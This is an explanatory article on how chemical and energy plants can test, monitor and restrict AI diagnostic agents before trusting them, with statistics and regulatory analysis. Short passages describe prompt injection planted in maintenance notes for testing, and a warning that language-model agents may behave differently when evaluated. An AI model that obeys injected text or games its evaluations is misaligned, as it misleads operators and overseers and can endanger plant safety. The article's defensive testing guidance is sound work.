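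*ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a press release on Chemical Online dated 2 September 2026, describes four agents from ControlRooms. One looks for anomalies across thousands of instruments, and another uses the plant's documents and procedures to suggest how to deal with them. The third records operators' observations, and the fourth writes the report for the next shift. ControlRooms says it is live at more than 30 plants, but this may include plants that use only its earlier software.

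Neither Honeywell nor ControlRooms gives an error rate. Honeywell's one performance figure is that, in several pilots, its platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. This means little without the number of predicted alarms that never came and the number of real alarms the platform missed. Lowering a detector's threshold can produce earlier warnings, but also more false ones. ControlRooms gives financial figures, such as one customer's projection of $25 million in additional operating earnings by 2030.

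Few published studies have measured these systems in real plants. Neither the study of CausalPulse at Bosch nor the study of GE Vernova's power-plant assistant compared the system's diagnoses with causes that a repair had confirmed.

Buyers differ in how much proof they ask for. At a trade show covered in Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026), panellists from two technology suppliers said that the Middle East was furthest along in adopting industrial AI and that North American companies were more cautious, partly because earlier digital projects had not delivered the expected results.

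### Setting the pass mark first

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises owners of operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment, to ask first whether an established tool would do the job, and then to write down what a new one must achieve. Its fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system must reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but the only requirement on errors is that false alarms should be "rare".

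Before relying on a diagnostic agent, a plant should decide what share of real faults the agent must diagnose correctly, how many false alerts the operators can handle, how long an answer may take and how often the agent may decline to give one. Engineers should set these numbers before they see any results, because afterwards they can nearly always find some measure on which the agent did well.

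### Replaying past incidents

The easiest test is to give the agent the data from a past disturbance, up to the moment when an operator would have needed an answer. Keeping out information that arrived later is difficult. A laboratory may take a sample at 10:00 and report the result at 14:00, but many databases file the result under 10:00. An agent that investigates an alarm at 10:05 would then see a measurement that no operator had. A work order to replace a valve's positioner, an incident report in the agent's document collection, or a drawing that shows the repair would also reveal the cause. Engineers therefore have to filter every item by the time it became available and restore the documents as they were on that day.

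The operators' response can also reveal the cause. If they correctly suspected a blocked filter and switched to the spare, the later trends show the disturbance fading. The engineers should end the record before the operators' first corrective action, or separately score any cases that include it.

Choosing the incidents matters as much as cutting the record. Incidents that people remember and document well tend to have clear causes, so a fair test includes every incident from a given period, including false alarms and upsets that corrected themselves. For real faults, the best evidence of the cause is a repair that ended the disturbance. The test must exclude incidents that developers used to write the prompts or adjust the tools.

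Even a perfect score on such a test proves less than it seems to. Suppose the agent makes no errors in 30 incidents. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest error rate that still gives the result a 5% chance follows from

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If an agent makes no errors on 30 incidents, the plant can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 10%. One error in the 30 raises that limit to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require about 300 incidents without an error, which is more than most plants have on record.

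The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent and resemble future ones. If 10 of the 30 were the same valve sticking, the test provides little evidence of how the agent would perform on the rest of the plant.

### Comparing the agent with the best existing tool

The plant should test its best existing method on the same incidents, whether that is a statistical classifier, a set of rules or an experienced engineer. In Kim's comparison, language models given a specialist's advice still did worse than the specialist alone.

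With 30 incidents, only a large difference between the agent and the existing tool is convincing. Suppose both name the right cause in 22 incidents, only the agent does in 5, only the existing tool does in 1, and neither does in 2. The agent is right in 27 incidents and the existing tool in 23, but their results differ in only six. If the tools were equally good, those six would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. Engineers can learn more from reading the six cases than from the totals. If the agent's five successes all depended on maintenance notes that the existing tool can't read, its advantage is probably real.

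### Damaging the data on purpose

Past incidents may include few sensor faults, so engineers should add some to the test data. They can make a reading drift, freeze it at its last value, delay it or delete it, then check whether the agent notices. When the remaining data can't identify the cause, the agent should say it doesn't know, and the scoring should reward that answer.

Editing a recording to simulate a sensor fault works only if no controller uses the sensor. Suppose an engineer adds 2 bar to a recorded pressure that a controller holds at its setpoint. In a real plant, the controller would have moved its valve until the false reading returned to the setpoint, leaving the true pressure too low. The edited recording instead shows a high reading and a valve that doesn't respond, which looks like a different fault. For sensors that a controller uses, the plant needs a simulator in which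 the control loop can react. CISA recommends testing first on separate infrastructure, then on realistic systems that may include real control hardware, and only then in production.

Text can also mislead an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns about prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. Testers can put such an instruction in a maintenance note or a supplier's manual. They should also add notes containing the kind of honest mistakes that technicians make.

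A plant should run the agent several times on each incident to test its consistency, but the repeated runs don't enlarge the sample. Ten runs on each of 30 incidents produce 300 answers but still cover only 30 incidents, so the 10% limit on the error rate doesn't change. The most useful result is the number of errors on each incident, which separates random errors from those the agent makes every time.

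### Silent operation and the base rate

In the next stage, the agent runs on live data and writes its answers to a log that operators can't see. This is the first stage that shows how the agent handles the plant's normal mix of alarms, most of which do not come from real faults.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 alarms are real faults, and the agent flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Then

real faults flagged = 20 × 0.95 = 19

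other alarms flagged = 980 × 0.05 = 49

share of alerts that are right = 19 / (19 + 49) = 19/68 ≈ 28%

The same agent would be right in 95% of its alerts on a test set with equal numbers of faults and harmless alarms. In the plant, catching all 20 faults would raise the share of correct alerts only from 28% to 29%. Wrongly flagging 1% of harmless alarms instead of 5% would raise that share to 66%. The language models in Kim's test had a similar false-alarm rate on a simulated plant, so the 5% is not pessimistic.

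If the agent names the right cause for 70% of the faults it flags, about 13 of the 68 alerts contain a correct diagnosis.

An agent like this could still be useful, because operators would investigate 68 alarms instead of 1,000, although they would miss one real fault. But they would need to know that most alerts are false and that the agent may not flag a real fault. CISA advises owners to find out how many false positives a system produces relative to true positives.

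The silent stage has to last long enough to measure the agent's reliability. If the 1,000 alarms are a year's worth, 28 days would bring about 77 alarms, of which one or two would be real faults. The plant would get a rough idea of the false-alert rate but learn almost nothing about how many faults the agent catches. Collecting 30 real faults would take 18 months. Chemical Online quotes ControlRooms as saying that its system can deliver value within 28 days. That may be true, but 28 days is too short to establish the system's reliability on real faults. A plant can shorten the silent stage by using replayed incidents to test how many faults the agent catches and live operation to measure false alerts.

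The Australian Signals Directorate warns that language-model agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Testing on live data also gives an agent fewer clues that it is being tested, because it receives ordinary alarms through its usual connections.

The maintenance crew should not see the agent's answers during this stage. If the agent blames a valve, the crew will inspect that valve first, and an old valve nearly always has something slightly wrong with it. The crew will then record the fault in the work order, which will seem to confirm the diagnosis even if the valve did not cause the disturbance.

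### Advisory use

The plant should start by showing operators the agent's diagnoses for one unit, and only for slow disturbances that leave time for checking. In a random share of cases, the crew can still make its own diagnosis before seeing the agent's, which keeps some of the evidence independent of the agent.

CISA advises setting thresholds below which the plant returns to tools without AI, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises reducing an agent's autonomy and access after failures. For instance, a plant that accepts a 10% error rate could review the agent after every 20 confirmed cases and suspend it if five or more diagnoses were wrong. An agent with a 10% error rate would be suspended in about 4% of reviews, and one whose error rate had risen to 20% in about 37%. Because a single review would usually miss that increase, the plant should also check error rates over longer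 periods.

### When to repeat the tests

A validation result applies to one version of the agent in one state of the plant. Several kinds of change should trigger new tests:

- a new version of the language model, including one that a cloud provider installs without asking
- changes to the prompt, the tools, the specialist or the document collection
- modifications to the plant's equipment, control logic, instruments or alarm limits
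- a feedstock, catalyst, product or production rate outside the range of the earlier tests
- a rise in errors or a marked change in the mix of alarms

After a change of model, engineers can rerun the stored incidents in a day or so. They should compare the two versions case by case, because the new model may have the same overall accuracy but fail on different faults. The contract should allow the plant to return to the old version if the new one does worse. CISA also wants vendors who discover that their AI can give improper advice to tell their customers.

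Testing the agent after a plant modification is harder because the old incidents predate the change. If engineers have added a recycle stream, for example, faults in that section may now produce different symptoms. The engineers can simulate faults in the modified section and return the agent to silent operation there, while operators keep using it elsewhere.

The agent's score on the stored incidents also becomes less informative each time developers adjust the prompt to fix the cases it got wrong. The plant should keep some incidents that the developers never see, and add new ones as they occur.

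An agent that learns during operation is harder to verify. ControlRooms advertises that every alert, voice note and resolution makes its agents smarter. If so, an agent that passed its tests in March will have changed by June, even if the underlying model is the same and only its stored notes are different. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, points out that continuous learning undermines earlier verification because the behaviour moves away from what the developers tested. The report's classification allows learning in operation only where the AI can't affect a safety function. A plant could freeze the agent's memory, update it at fixed intervals and retest the agent each time.

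### Reading, advising and acting

How much proof an agent needs depends on what it may do.

| Authority | What can go wrong | What to show first |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Plant data leaks, or the connection gives attackers a way in | The agent has no route for changing anything in the control system |
| Advise | Operators lose time, overlook the real fault or make a harmful change | The agent has passed the tests above, and operators can catch its errors |
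| Act | The plant changes before anyone has checked the diagnosis | Every permitted action is safe even if the diagnosis is wrong |

If an agent only reads plant data, its accuracy hardly matters until someone uses its answers. The main concern is how the agent connects to the control network. CISA prefers designs in which the control network sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to that network.

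Letting an agent act is a bigger step than letting it advise. CISA notes that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. High average accuracy doesn't solve this, because an agent that is usually right can still take a dangerous action, such as draining a vessel that is already leaking. Engineers can limit the agent's actions instead of trying to prove that every diagnosis will be right. For example, they might limit it to reducing a feed by up to 5% for an hour, and use simulation and a hazard study to show that this is harmless whatever the actual fault is. Some actions will fail that test, for instance where a lower feed makes a heater overheat.

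The Australian Signals Directorate says that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It suggests sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

Honeywell's platform already goes beyond advice. It also sits closer to the equipment than the language models CISA described in guidance a few months earlier, which it said typically work in business networks on data exported from the plant. The platform may not conflict with that description, because Honeywell has not said whether its agents use a language model, but a buyer should ask whether they do.

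### Why the shutdown system stays separate

A plant's last automatic protection is its safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state. The international standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511. It grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail when the plant needs them: less than once in 10 demands at level 1, once in 100 at level 2 and once in 1,000 at level 3. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take n tests without a failure, where

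n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 29 tests for level 1, 299 for level 2 and 2,995 for level 3. Engineers normally rely on known component failure rates, a simple design and a controlled development process instead of such counts, but none of these is available for a language model. The Bureau of Indian Standards document puts AI components in three classes, the third being for those whose risk no known method can reduce enough. According to the document, deep-learning models are expected to fall into the second or third class. A general-purpose language model would probably belong in the third.

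The agent and the shutdown system must also be separate, because their failure rates can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. Suppose a wrong response by the agent lets one upset in 10 develop, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in one upset in 1,000. But if both rely on a pressure sensor that is wrong in one upset in 200, and its error causes both to fail, they fail together at least five times as often. The shutdown system therefore needs its own sensors and logic, and the agent must not be able to change the system's limits, reset it or switch off parts of it.

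An agent without any such access can still compromise the shutdown system, because an operator may bypass an interlock to keep the plant running if the agent concludes that a high-pressure reading is false. The agent may be right, since biased sensors are common, but its diagnosis alone should never justify a bypass. The operator needs an independent measurement and the plant's normal authorisation. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and deciding whether to trust a shutdown sensor is a safety decision.

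### What the guidance, standards and laws require

None of the main texts was written for diagnostic agents alone. The table shows how they apply to an agent that gives advice and can't change anything in the plant.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a purely advisory agent? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's principles for operational technology | Voluntary guidance | Yes |
| Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents | Guidance | Yes, though its focus is on IT systems |
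| IEC 61511 | Published standard | Not directly, unless the plant counts on the agent to reduce risk |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, for information | Its classification has a level for such uses |
| US and EU rules on managing changes | Law for sites with major hazards | Usually |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Law, with duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Usually not |

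The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the strictest advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Diagnosis may be low-risk if people check every answer, but it is hard to call non-sensitive, because agents work best with drawings, control logic and safety information, which CISA lists among the data most valuable to attackers. Taken literally, the advice would rule out many of the agents now on sale.

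IEC 61511 does not restrict an agent that stays outside the safety functions. The standard becomes relevant if the plant's risk assessment relies on operators to respond to an alarm that the agent now filters, ranks or explains. The engineers then have to reassess whether the operators will still respond in time.

Under the Bureau of Indian Standards document, most advisory agents probably belong to usage level C, which covers AI that isn't part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly. The document's example is AI that changes how often the safety system has to intervene, and good or bad advice to operators does that. Level D requires the AI to be separate enough to have no effect on the safety function, which is difficult to claim for advice that people follow.

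A more binding successor is in development. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes a first part with requirements for AI and functional safety. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

Management-of-change rules may have the most practical effect, although they don't mention AI. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) process safety rule applies to sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals. It requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the employer has to consider its technical basis and its effect on safety, and train the people it affects. The EU's Seveso III Directive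 requires major-hazard sites to have procedures for planning modifications. Even an agent that only displays advice counts as a change once a procedure requires operators to consult it, or once the plant assigns fewer people to a shift because of it.

The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification, such as a new pump with the same rating. A new version of a language model is harder to classify because no specification describes its behaviour in enough detail. The plant should treat the update as a change unless it can show that the new version passes the same tests as the old one.

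### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft guidelines explain that an AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act in two cases. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws, such as those for pressure equipment, and needs an outside assessment. In the second, it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The infrastructure uses listed there are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so an agent at a power station can fall under the second case. Chemical plants and refineries are not listed, so an agent there would normally be high-risk only through the product laws.

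Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. Three new provisions on safety components also apply from that date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

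The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance or automate work don't qualify.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines also exclude functions that are merely informative. One of the European Commission's examples, which is close to a diagnostic agent, is a system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid and warns the control centre, where an operator decides what to do. The Commission does not consider it high-risk because it is one precaution among several and a false warning does not by itself cause an outage. By contrast, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network counts as a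 safety component.

This reasoning takes little account of how people act on wrong advice. A false warning does not itself cause an outage, but an operator who believes it may switch the wrong load. The boundary is also less clear than the example suggests. The draft separately lists anomaly detection systems that support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability and shutdown procedures, but does not state that these systems lack a safety function. An agent that advises a power station on whether to shut down could be classed with them.

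Sales material may matter because so much depends on the provider's stated purpose. Honeywell describes its platform as designed to "optimize production and increase safety". A European power company buying a product described this way should get the intended purpose in writing and ask whether the vendor considers the product high-risk.

Regardless of how a system is classified, the amended Act requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The plant could train its staff on incidents that the agent misdiagnosed in the plant's own tests.
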